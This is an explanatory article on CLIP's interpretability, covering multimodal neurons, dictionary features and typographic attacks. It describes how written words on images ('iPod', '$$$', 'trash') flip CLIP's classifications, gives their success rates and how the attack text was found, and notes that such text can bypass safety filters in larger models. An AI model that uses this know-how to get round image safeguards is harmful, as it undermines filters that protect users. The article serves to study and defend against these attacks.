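# Written words and pictured objects in CLIP: neurons, dictionary features and typographic attacks

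## How CLIP classifies images, and what it means to separate reading from seeing

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns images and short texts into vectors of the same length, so a program can measure how well a text fits an image. People use it to label and search images without training a new classifier for each task, and developers build its image half into larger systems that describe images or answer questions about them.

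CLIP is known to be vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone adds writing to an image and CLIP answers with the written word instead of the pictured thing. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a cat that CLIP labels a goose once the word "Goose" is placed across it. *Dyslexify* (Hufe and colleagues, 2025) notes that in larger vision-language models, the same trick can bypass safety filters or divert a model from its task. Researchers have therefore asked whether CLIP handles writing ("reading") separately from pictured things ("seeing"), and whether they can switch off the reading.

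### Two encoders and a similarity score

CLIP consists of two networks, which Radford and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The image encoder takes pixels and the text encoder takes a caption. Each outputs one vector, the embedding. The score for an image *I* and a text *t* is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

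$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\;\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|}$$

It depends only on the angle between the vectors and runs from −1 to 1.

OpenAI trained both encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Each training step computes the similarity of every image to every caption in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusts the weights to raise the similarity of matching pairs and lower that of mismatched pairs. This comparison is the "contrastive" part of CLIP's name.

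CLIP's training images have no object labels, so the captions are its only guide to what matters in them. When a caption names the shop in a photograph, training therefore rewards the image encoder for picking up the letters on the shop's sign. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP had learned to recognise rendered text, which is writing that appears in an image as pixels. Liu and colleagues attribute CLIP's ability to recognise both objects and words to the contrastive objective.

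Once trained, CLIP can sort images into classes that nobody trained it to tell apart, which is why the procedure goes by the name of zero-shot classification. The user lists the candidate classes, puts each name into a template such as "A photo of a cat.", and runs the results through the text encoder. CLIP's answer is the class whose text embedding has the highest similarity to the image embedding. To get probabilities, the program multiplies each similarity by a scale factor *s* and applies the softmax function:

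$$p(c \mid I) = \frac{e^{\,s\cdot \text{sim}(I,t_c)}}{\sum_k e^{\,s\cdot \text{sim}(I,t_k)}}$$

CLIP learns the scale factor during training, along with its other parameters, up to a cap of 100. According to the code page for OpenAI's *CLIP*, the released model's scores are cosine similarities times 100.

### A cat, a goose and a scale factor of 100

The numbers in this example are invented. A user gives CLIP two classes, "cat" and "goose", and a photograph of a cat, first as it is and then with the word "goose" written on it.

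| Image | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "goose" | Gap after scaling by 100 | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 0.25 | 0.22 | 3 in favour of cat | about 95% cat |
| Same photograph with "goose" written on it | 0.24 | 0.29 | 5 in favour of goose | about 99% goose |

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 3 in favor of cat makes cat e³, or about 20, times as likely as goose, so its probability is about 20/21. A gap of 5 in favor of goose makes goose about 148 times as likely as cat.

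Gaps of this size are realistic. In a sample output on OpenAI's code page, CLIP gives one test image a 65.31% probability of showing a snake and 12.29% of showing a turtle. Working backwards through the softmax shows that the two similarities differ by less than 0.02, so a very small shift in the embedding can change the answer.

In the example, the writing lowers the similarity to "cat" by only 0.01 but raises the similarity to "goose" by 0.07. The embedding still contains the evidence for a cat, but "goose" now scores higher. If an intervention removes 0.04 of the 0.07 that the writing added, goose has 0.25 against 0.24 for cat, and CLIP still answers "goose", with a probability of about 73%. If it removes 0.06, the answer flips to "cat" at about the same confidence. The usual measure, object accuracy, is the share of attacked images whose pictured object CLIP still names correctly, so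 it changes only when an answer flips. It can jump after a small further reduction in the effect of the writing, and it can be high while a good part of that effect remains.

### Inside the image encoder

OpenAI built some versions of CLIP on convolutional networks and others on vision transformers. Most work on dictionary features uses the transformer versions. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image of height *H* and width *W* into *N* = *HW*/*P*² square patches of side *P* and turns each into a vector called a patch token. The CLIP version ViT-B/32 uses 32-pixel patches, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 49 patch tokens. A word 100 pixels wide touches at least four patches, so no single token holds the whole word at the start.

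The network adds one more vector to the sequence, the class token, which does not correspond to any part of the image. After the last layer, CLIP computes the image embedding from the class token alone. Information in the patches, whether about fur or letters, can therefore affect the classification only if it reaches the class token.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over all the tokens and copies in a mixture of their contents according to those weights. The weights add up to one, so more attention to a patch with writing in it means less attention to everything else, including patches that show the pictured object. Each layer also contains an MLP, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. The Base size of the vision transformer has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the Large size has 24 layers with 16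 heads each.

Each attention sublayer and each MLP adds its output to the token's current vector, where later layers can pick it up. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The additive design has a convenient consequence, which Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, exploit. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the image embedding is a sum with one term for every combination of layer *l*, head *h* and token *i*, plus the contributions of the MLPs and of the initial class token. The attention terms have the form

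$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}\,z_i^{\,l-1}$$

Here *z* is the token's vector before the layer, *α* is the head's attention weight from the class token to that token, *W* is the head's transformation, and *P* (no longer the patch size) is the final projection into the space that images and texts share. Each term is a vector in that space, so a researcher can compare it with a text embedding. For example, they can measure how much the patches containing the word "goose" add to the similarity with the caption "a photo of a goose", and through which heads.

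Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what depends on it. They replaced a component's direct contribution with its average over a set of images, which removed any information about the particular image. Doing this to all the MLPs together lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 75.25% to 74.12% in an open reproduction of the Large model. Among the attention layers, only the last four had a large direct effect.

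The ablation measures only direct contributions, so it can miss work done in earlier layers. For example, an early layer could assemble letters into a word within the patch tokens, and a late head could then copy the word to the class token. The ablation would attribute the whole process to the late head. Later studies of heads that specialise in lettering have the same ambiguity when they measure only direct contributions.

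### Neurons, dictionaries and features

A neuron is one of the network's own units, such as one of the 3,072 hidden units in an MLP block of the Base model. In 2021, researchers first traced the typographic attack to neurons in CLIP that respond both to a pictured thing and to its written name. Many neurons, however, respond to several things with no apparent connection. These polysemantic neurons are poor units for studying reading and seeing, because a neuron that responds to cats and to the word "discount" shows very little about how CLIP relates cats to the word "cat".

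Dictionary learning replaces neurons with a larger set of units. The idea is that an activation vector is approximately a sum of a few directions out of a very long list, where each direction stands for something recognisable. The list is the dictionary, and each entry is a feature (many papers say "latent"). The usual tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. For an activation vector *x*, the encoder computes the feature activations *z*, and the decoder rebuilds *x* from them:

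$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of the encoder matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> determines how strongly one feature activates, and the matching column of the decoder matrix *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its activation. The vectors *b* are constant offsets. Training minimises

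$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, penalizes the total size of the activations and so pushes most of them to zero; *λ* sets its strength. The penalty also shrinks the activations that should be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a "top-k" rule, which keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and they train on the reconstruction error alone. The rule fixes the number of active features in advance. It also makes features compete, so a feature can drop to zero because others have grown stronger, even though what it responds to in the image has not changed.

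Researchers have trained both kinds on CLIP. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) learned 30,000 features from the class token after the last layer and kept 64 active per image. Sparsity varies a good deal between dictionaries. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained L1 dictionaries on the patch tokens of ViT-B/32 and counted 300 to 700 active features per patch, against 20 to 50 per token for the language model GPT-2. With several hundred active features per patch, a single image has too many to inspect one by one.

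Some limits of the method bear directly on reading and seeing.

- The reconstruction is never exact. Dreyer and colleagues write the activation as the sum of its features plus an error term, and information about lettering can sit in that error, where no feature represents it. A dictionary without a feature for the word "goose" is therefore weak evidence that CLIP does not represent the word.
- The training images matter too. Dreyer and colleagues, and Joseph and colleagues for their general-purpose dictionaries, used ImageNet, whose photographs show objects and contain lettering only incidentally. A dictionary has little reason to spend entries on words that seldom appear in its training images.
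- Many entries may never activate at all. Gao and colleagues, working on language models, found up to 90% "dead" features when they took no countermeasures, and 7% in their largest dictionary when they did.

A transcoder has nearly the same structure and a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train theirs to take the input of an MLP block and predict the block's output:

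$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce its own input, so it describes what an activation contains at one point in the network. A transcoder is trained to reproduce what the network computes next, so it gives a sparse approximation of that step of the computation.

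Transcoders make it easier than autoencoders do to trace how features affect one another across layers. A feature's direct contribution to a feature in a later transcoder is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. That dot product is the same for every input. Transcoder features also seem about as interpretable as autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from a language model, without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder's features interpretable and 38 of the autoencoder's. Liu and colleagues have adapted the transcoder to attention blocks in CLIP.

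### Four kinds of response and a test that tells them apart

Suppose a feature activates strongly on photographs of stop signs. Looking at those photographs will not settle whether the feature responds to the red octagon, to the letters S-T-O-P, to the combination, or to lettering of any sort, because in ordinary photographs they occur together. Four kinds of response need to be kept apart:

- A text-form feature responds to the presence of lettering, whatever it says.
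- A word feature responds to one particular written word and not to the thing it names.
- An object feature responds to a pictured thing and not to its written name.
- A mixed feature responds both to the pictured thing and to its written name. A neuron can be mixed in the same sense.

The test consists of images that differ only in the ingredient at issue. For the concept "cat", an experimenter presents the picture alone, the word alone on a plain background, the picture with the word on it, and the plain background with neither. A fifth image carries scrambled letters, such as "tca", in the same typeface, size and position as the word. In the ideal case the kinds of feature produce these patterns:

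| Feature | Picture of a cat | Word "cat" | Both | Neither | Scrambled "tca" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-form | off | on | on | off | on |
| Word | off | on | on | off | off |
| Object | on | off | on | off | off |
| Mixed | on | on | on | off | off |

Without the scrambled letters, a text-form feature and a word feature would look identical. A feature can also fit none of the four kinds. For example, a feature for book covers might respond to both a pictured book and any lettering, scrambled or not. Only the empty background distinguishes this feature from one that is active on every image.

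The column for picture and word together is "on" in every row, so it is useful only if the size of the response is measured too. If an object feature's activation drops when the word appears, the writing has interfered with the feature's response to the object. This can happen because CLIP's attention has moved from the cat to the letters or, in a top-k dictionary, because newly active text features have displaced the object feature from the k features the dictionary keeps. Only the first is a change in CLIP itself. An experimenter can distinguish the two by checking the feature's activation before the top-k rule applies.

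Activations are graded, so we have to choose a threshold for "on". A feature that responds at full strength to pictures of cats and at a tenth of that strength to the word "cat" will count as an object feature or a mixed one depending on that threshold. Testing one concept is also not enough. A convincing word feature should stay off for words with similar spellings ("car", "cap") and for words with similar meanings ("kitten"). Otherwise, it is responding to letter shapes or to a topic.

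The test concerns what a feature responds to, which can differ from how it affects CLIP's output. Dreyer and colleagues criticise earlier work on CLIP for describing what features encode while overlooking how they drive predictions. For example, a feature for the word "goose" may activate reliably but barely change the image's similarity to the caption "a photo of a goose". A text-form feature that seems to carry no meaning may have a large effect on predictions.

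### Three meanings of separation

Claims that reading and seeing are "separate" or "disentangled" in CLIP can mean that different features respond to written words and pictured objects, that different parts of the network carry information about each, or that someone can remove one ability without harming the other. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

The claim that different features respond to written words and pictured objects is about the dictionary, and the paired test is the way to check it. A dictionary with many word, text-form and object features and few mixed ones would support the claim. But researchers train the dictionary and choose its size, and Gao and colleagues observe that features become sparser and more specific as dictionaries grow. A small dictionary might therefore hold one mixed "cat" feature where a larger one, trained on the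 same activations, holds an object feature and a word feature. We would want to see the separation persist across dictionaries of different sizes before attributing it to CLIP.

If different parts of CLIP handle reading and seeing, the division would have to appear in its layers, attention heads or tokens. The tokens are partly divided from the start, since the letters and the cat mostly occupy different patches. Information from both reaches the class token, but whether it gets there by different routes is an open question. Liu and colleagues argue that the attention head is the right unit for answering it, and several groups have looked for heads that copy mainly from lettering. Separate routes would not guarantee separate content, because a head that copies only from patches containing writing may still add "goose" to the class token in the same direction that a picture of a goose would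 produce.

That last possibility would make removal easy at the head and nearly impossible afterwards. An experimenter can remove a feature by subtracting its decoder direction, multiplied by its activation, from the activation vector. If the directions of the word feature and the object feature overlap, subtracting the word feature also removes part of the object's representation. Two features can therefore be clearly distinct in the paired test and still be hard to remove separately.

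Removal is also the most practically important meaning, because it defends against the attack. To succeed, it must raise object accuracy on attacked images while keeping clean accuracy, the accuracy on images without added text, the same. But successful removal does not by itself show that CLIP separates reading from seeing internally. Painting over the word before the image enters the network would also let CLIP recognise the cat again, without any such separation. Cutting off attention to the patches that contain writing does nearly the same thing.

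A CLIP model that had lost the ability to read could keep its clean accuracy on photographs of animals and furniture, because that test hardly involves reading. The loss would show up on images of shop signs, product labels and street names, where the writing is often the best evidence of what the picture shows.

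## Neurons that respond to a thing and to its written name

The first explanation of the typographic attack was based on single neurons. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to photographs of a subject, drawings of it and writing about it. They called these neurons multimodal, after cells that neuroscientists had recorded in the human brain. One of those cells, described in 2005, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

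The 2021 study concentrates on RN50x4, a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a convolutional network (a ResNet-50 scaled up fourfold). Such a network has no patch tokens and no class token. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the image and outputs one map per filter, which records how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each position. A "neuron" in this study is one such filter in the last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 of them. An attention step then reduces the maps to a single vector. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the list of all neuron activations at position *i*, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is the weight that the attention step gives to that position, the image embedding is

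$$y = W_o \sum_i A_i\, W_v\, x_i$$

where *W<sub>o</sub>* and *W<sub>v</sub>* are learned matrices. So the neurons sit one step before the output, and their effect on CLIP's answer is fairly easy to work out.

### Ways of finding out what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run a large set of images through the network and look at the ones that excite it most. These "dataset examples" are real images, but they have the same weakness as the stop sign photographs, because lettering and objects occur together in them. The strongest examples can also be unrepresentative. Without seeing the activations, Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images that excited one East African neuron to different degrees. The strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations were far more common and came mostly from images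 of people, and the neuron seemed to respond to their ethnicity.

Feature visualization starts from the neuron instead. A program changes the pixels of an image step by step so as to raise the neuron's activation, and the result is a synthetic picture of what excites it. This works badly for a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, because the picture either muddles them together or shows only one. Goh and colleagues therefore introduced a version that steers the picture towards a chosen theme, or facet. They collect images of the theme and train a linear classifier, on activations in a lower layer, to tell these images from ordinary ones. The program then maximises

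$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x)\odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

The function *g* maps the image *x* to the lower layer, *f* maps the lower layer to the neuron's activation, and *w* holds the weights of the theme classifier. The gradient ∇*f* is large for the parts of the lower layer that matter to the neuron, so multiplying by it filters out the parts of the theme irrelevant to the neuron. OpenAI's post about the study shows pictures for text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature facets.

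A text facet will produce lettering-like images for nearly any neuron, because the second term of the objective rewards them. It is a good guide to which words would excite a neuron, but not to how strongly. The researchers got better evidence of that by rendering dictionary words as black-on-white images and recording which words excited each neuron most. This corresponds to the "word alone" condition of the paired test.

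### The Spider-Man neuron and the finance neuron

Neuron 244 in RN50x4 responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic drawings of the character and spider-themed icons, and to images of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it with a neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier trained on labelled photographs without captions. That neuron responds to people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

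The finance neuron, number 1330, responds to images of piggy banks and to the string "$$$", according to OpenAI. The study lists "price", "cheap" and "$" among the text that activates the neuron for piggy banks. None of these strings names a piggy bank, so the neuron only loosely fits the definition of a mixed neuron. It responds to the topic of money, in both pictures and writing. Many other neurons in the layer are similar. A neuron for yellow responds to the colour and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon", and one for Barack Obama also responds, more weakly, to Michelle Obama. The researchers suggest treating these neurons as a visual version of the topic features that language models learn.

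They attribute the neurons to the training objective. The text encoder can represent abstract topics because captions are made of words. For an image and its caption to get similar vectors, either the text encoder must stop representing those topics or the image encoder must learn to represent them too. A photograph of a spider and a photograph of a sign reading "spider" may both have captions about spiders, so training pushes their vectors closer together.

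The study does not establish how many neurons are mixed. The researchers classified a sample of 50 from the last layer and judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6% neither. An interpretable neuron is not necessarily mixed, since the layer also has neurons for art styles, colours and counting.

Some neurons respond to the form of writing. One of these "typographic" neurons detects the ending "-ing", and its activation falls roughly with the number of letters that would have to change to produce the string that activates it most. It still responds when the font size changes or the text is rotated. The researchers suspect that such neurons help CLIP represent text it cannot fully read. By the definitions above, they are closest to word features, though they respond to fragments of spelling. So even this one layer contains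 some units for reading that are separate from those for recognizing objects.

However, the layer does not cleanly separate spelling from meaning. The researchers treated its response to a rendered word, minus the average response over 10,000 words, as a kind of word embedding. The nearest neighbours of "Xbox" were mostly related in meaning ("Gaming", "Nintendo", "Playstation"), but they included "Box" and "Lightbox". Without the subtraction, two rendered words can have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, because every image shows black lettering on white. Much of the layer's response to a word on a blank page is therefore a response to the presence of text, whatever the word.

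Some neurons also respond to unrelated subjects with similarly spelled names. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The researchers call these neurons "conjoined" because the concepts overlap superficially in one facet, here the first letters of a written word, but otherwise diverge in several directions. They do not rule out that the shared spelling is a coincidence. If it is not, a neuron can come to respond to pictures of things because of how their names are spelled, which is hard to reconcile with a neat division between reading and seeing in single neurons.

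### How dollar signs turn a dog into a piggy bank

To follow a neuron's influence as far as the answer, Goh and colleagues used a sparse linear probe. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit on top of a finished network, whose own weights stay fixed. It gives each class *c* a score that is a weighted sum of neuron activations:

$$\text{score}_c = b_c + \sum_n w_{c,n}\, x_n$$

The weights are learned from labelled ImageNet photographs. "Sparse" means that a penalty drives most weights to zero, leaving each class with three neurons on average. The resulting classifier is poor, with the right class among its five best guesses 56.4% of the time, but having so few weights makes it easy to see why it gives an answer.

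Suppose "poodle" depends on a dog neuron and a curly-fur neuron, and "piggy bank" depends on the finance neuron and a toy neuron. The activations and weights below are invented.

| | Photograph of a poodle | Same photograph with "$$$" on it |
|---|---|---|
| Dog neuron | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Curly-fur neuron | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Finance neuron | 0 | 3.0 |
| Toy neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poodle score (1.5 × dog + 1.0 × curly fur) | 4.0 | 3.7 |
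| Piggy-bank score (2.0 × finance + 1.0 × toy) | 0.5 | 6.5 |

The probe learned its weight of 2.0 from photographs of piggy banks, which excite the finance neuron. The dollar signs excite the same neuron. The probe receives only the neuron's activation of 3.0, which would be the same for a piggy bank, so the score for "piggy bank" jumps and the answer changes, even though the evidence for a dog is almost unchanged.

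Zero-shot classification works in much the same way, except that the weights come from the text encoder. If we ignore differences between positions in the image, the attention step is roughly linear, and the score before normalisation is

$$x_{\text{img}}^{T}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}$$

where *x*<sub>text</sub> is the embedding of the caption and *W* is a fixed matrix. The product *W x*<sub>text</sub> plays the part of the probe's weights, with one number per neuron for any caption the user cares to write. The researchers admit that the approximation is somewhat extreme. They checked it for captions about emotions, by taking the neuron that should matter most to an emotion word, raising its activation artificially while the network processed a blank image, and confirming that the score for the word rose.

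That check shows that a single neuron can change the output. The corresponding experiment for the typographic attack would be to switch off the finance neuron in attacked images and see whether the model answers "poodle" again, but the study reports no such ablation. This would work in the invented example, because only the finance neuron passes the effect of the dollar signs on to the answer. It might not work in RN50x4, where about 2,560 neurons feed the embedding and others may pass on that effect too.

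### How often the attacks worked

Writing "pizza" over a photograph of a chihuahua changes the leading answer from "Chihuahua" at 17.5% to "pizza" at 83.7%. "Pretzel", "broccoli" and "hot dog" are also among the leading guesses, which suggests that the writing shifts the answer towards food in general as well as towards the matching class name. A meerkat with "iPod" written over it is classified as an iPod at 95.5%.

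To measure how often this happens, Goh and colleagues wrote a short text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, in the same font and the same eight places. They counted an attack as successful if the top answer became the target class, and left out images that CLIP had already assigned to that class. The classifier was a linear probe on RN50x4 that got 74.2% of the images right without added text, so it cannot have been the three-neuron probe described above.

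| Text written on the image | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks in the study succeeded on 97% of images while changing about 7% of the pixels. For piggy bank, waste container and Siamese cat, the researchers found the attack text by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular writing. For "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library", they tried short class names until some worked.

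These results strongly support the claim that the last layer mixes pictures and writing. The linear probe learns its weights from photographs, without captions or class names in words, yet the written word "trash" makes it predict the class for bins. Real bins often have "trash" written on them, so a probe trained on such photographs could learn to use a pure word feature as evidence for the class. This could explain part of the effect, and the same might hold for iPods and libraries. It is much less plausible for Siamese cats and the word "meow", where the success rate is lower but still nearly half.

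We also cannot work out object accuracy, which a defender would want to know, from these figures. An image whose top answer changes from "poodle" to a class other than the attack's target counts as a failed attack, so the 63.6% of images on which "$$$" failed did not all keep their correct label.

In the best-known demonstrations, OpenAI's team attached handwritten labels to household items and photographed them, and found that this often changed CLIP's classification. OpenAI stresses that the method needs only pen and paper. The Decoder describes the most famous case, an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod", which CLIP classified as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, CLIP was more confident about the iPod than it had been about the unlabelled apple. These photographs come without a success rate. Some press accounts made the attack sound more reliable than it was. Vice's *ultra sophisticated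 computer vision defeated by pen and paper* reported that dollar signs over a dog, a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and vaulted ceilings gave "piggy bank" every time. That is true of the published pictures, but in the table above the same attack succeeded on only a little over a third of images.

Written words can also help CLIP answer correctly. In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), a separate test of attacks on CLIP, stickers with the relevant words raised accuracy markedly. Small changes to the pixels still flipped the answer with the sticker in place, so a written label does not override everything else in the image.

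Goh and colleagues compare the attack with the Stroop effect, in which people name the ink colour of a word more slowly and less accurately when the word spells a different colour. When they tested CLIP on similar stimuli, using zero-shot classification to identify the ink colour, it made errors at a very high rate. People can slow down to get the answer right, but CLIP uses the same amount of computation for every image.

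### Concepts without a neuron of their own

CLIP represents most of the people it can identify with combinations of related neurons, not with a neuron for each person. Goh and colleagues mention that a Donald Trump neuron, which responds weakly to his vice president Mike Pence, contributes to representing Pence. Their study therefore does not support the idea that CLIP stores each concept in one neuron, or that a typographic attack consists of setting off the right one. Which concepts get their own neuron varies between models and seems partly a matter of chance. Every CLIP model they examined has a neuron for Australia, but not all of them seem to have one for the United Kingdom.

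San Francisco is the clearest example of a concept without a known neuron. OpenAI's researchers ran their own photographs through CLIP and noticed that it could often identify pictures taken there, and sometimes the neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but did not find one, and the concept did not break down into neurons for simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the activations encode the information as a direction, or in some more complicated form.

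Dictionary entries are directions of this kind, so the 2021 study already gives a reason to look beyond single neurons. If the written and pictured forms of a concept differ along a direction that no single neuron follows, a neuron-by-neuron search will either miss the concept or find one neuron that responds to both forms, where better-chosen units would show two features. A mixed neuron is therefore only weak evidence about whether CLIP as a whole separates the two forms. In 2022 researchers tried to separate them by learning a projection of the whole image embedding.

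### "Read first, look later"

Within weeks, Noever and Miller Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried a wide range of further attacks on CLIP and described its tendency to "read first, look later". They used the 1,000 ImageNet classes and compared CLIP's answers with those of ResNeXt, a classifier with no text encoder. CLIP classified an apple with "bee" written over it as a bee with more than 98% confidence. It did the same with an apple labelled "beetle", which they attributed to CLIP choosing the nearest class on its list. It is unclear from this example whether CLIP matched the word by meaning or by spelling, since bees and beetles are both insects and "beetle" begins with "bee".

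Their counterexamples are more useful. A small "bike" label on a photograph of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, but larger labels ("mountain bike", "oxcart") changed it. "Meat loaf" written on an empty crossword puzzle fooled CLIP, but when other words filled the background, the label had to be much larger to do so. In another test, black letters fooled CLIP but red ones did not. When they spelled "alphabet" in letters made of spider web, CLIP answered "spider web".

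These are all single images with no success rates, so they show that size, clutter and colour can matter but not how much. The competition between reading and seeing takes place inside the image encoder, because the text encoder never receives the picture. Noever and Miller Noever's explanation, that CLIP's text transformer dominates its image network, therefore needs correcting.

### Single neurons in vision transformers

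Three years later, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied single neurons in a vision transformer, mainly ViT-B/32, in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. A neuron's influence is harder to measure there than in the last layer of RN50x4. MLP neurons add almost nothing directly to the image embedding, as the same researchers had found in 2023 by ablating whole layers. Switching off a single neuron also reveals little, because many neurons carry the same concept and later layers compensate.

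They measured the route in between, in which a neuron writes to the tokens and later attention heads copy what it wrote to the class token. For neuron *n* in layer *l* and image *I*, this second-order effect is

$$\phi_n^{l}(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\big(p_i^{\,l,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{\,l',h}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,W^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big)$$

The first bracket, which depends on the image, is the neuron's activation *p* at token *i* times the attention from head *h* in the later layer *l'* to that token. The second bracket, which is the same for every image, is the neuron's output vector *w* after it passes through the head and the final projection.

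The effect comes mostly from neurons in layers 8 to 10 of the 12. When the researchers replaced the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the neurons' activations instead, which lets later layers compensate, accuracy was 52.3%. Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images.

They also found that each neuron's effect on the embedding could be approximated by a single direction, scaled up or down for each image. Replacing the true effects with this approximation barely reduced accuracy. If a written word and a pictured object excite the same neuron, then under this approximation the neuron pushes the embedding in the same direction for both, and later steps cannot use that push to determine which of the two was in the image. The researchers tested the approximation on ImageNet photographs, not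 on images with conflicting writing, so applying it to typographic attacks is only a reasonable guess.

Because these directions lie in the space that images share with texts, the researchers could describe each one as a sum of text embeddings. They used a method that picks a small set of texts from a pool of up to 30,000 common words or about 28,000 image descriptions. The chosen texts mixed different kinds of things. One neuron's words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its image descriptions included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The images on which the neurons had their largest effects were similarly mixed.

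To check that these overlaps matter, Gandelsman and colleagues used them to make misleading pictures. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they found words that important neurons associate with the wrong class, then had an image generator draw the right object with the things those words name. CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures as deer. For the four other pairs, the average was between 5.3 and 8.0, and pictures built from randomly chosen neurons were almost never misclassified. Of the four methods they compared, only theirs produced any successful pictures for ships and trucks.

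These multiple meanings differ in kind from those of the Spider-Man neuron, because yachts and convertibles are both pictured things. The study did not show the neurons any images of words, and the texts in its descriptions are captions that went through the text encoder. It establishes that neurons in CLIP's vision transformers are polysemantic, but not how many respond to both a thing and its written name.

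### A different network from the one with dictionaries

The studies that used dictionaries to look for CLIP's response to writing worked with vision transformers. In one of them, Joseph and colleagues found that 10–15% of the neurons in ViT-B/32, and about the same share of dictionary features, are steerable, meaning that raising their activation changes CLIP's output in a specific way. Because the dictionaries have many more entries than the network has neurons, they contain thousands more steerable units. Joseph and colleagues also suppressed features to defend against typographic attacks, using the network's own neurons as a control.

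There seems to be no published dictionary for RN50x4. The closest work is *Discover-then-Name* (2024), in which Rao, Mahajan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output features of CLIP's smaller ResNet-50 and of two vision transformers. People who looked at the images that most excite each unit found the dictionary features more consistent than CLIP's own neurons. But Rao and colleagues named each feature by finding the word, out of 20,000, whose text embedding lies closest to the feature's direction, so a feature for the written word "goose" and a feature for pictured geese could both be named "goose". They did not test the features on rendered words, so their dictionary does not show whether the mixed neurons of 2021 separate into word features and object features.

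Work on the neurons of CLIP's convolutional networks has continued on a small scale. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits each last-layer neuron's contribution to the output by the attention head it passes through. Some of the neuron-head pairs look less polysemantic than others, but polysemanticity remains, and the method applies only to the last layer.

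So nobody has checked which dictionary features correspond to the Spider-Man neuron or the finance neuron. A feature in ViT-B/32 that responds only to the written word "spider" would be consistent with a neuron in RN50x4 that responds to both the word and pictures of spiders, because the two networks may represent spiders differently. They differ in architecture, and even CLIP models with the same architecture differ in which concepts have their own neuron. To show that dictionaries separate what neurons mix, an experimenter would have to compare the neurons and features of the same layer of the same network on the same paired images.

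## Spelling and meaning in CLIP's image embedding

Zero-shot classification uses only the image embedding, so a typographic attack has to change that embedding, whichever neurons are involved. A written word could change it in several ways. The embedding may record the word's letters (spelling). It may place the word near related words, such as "Germany" near "Berlin" (word meaning). Or it may move towards photographs of the thing the word names (object meaning).

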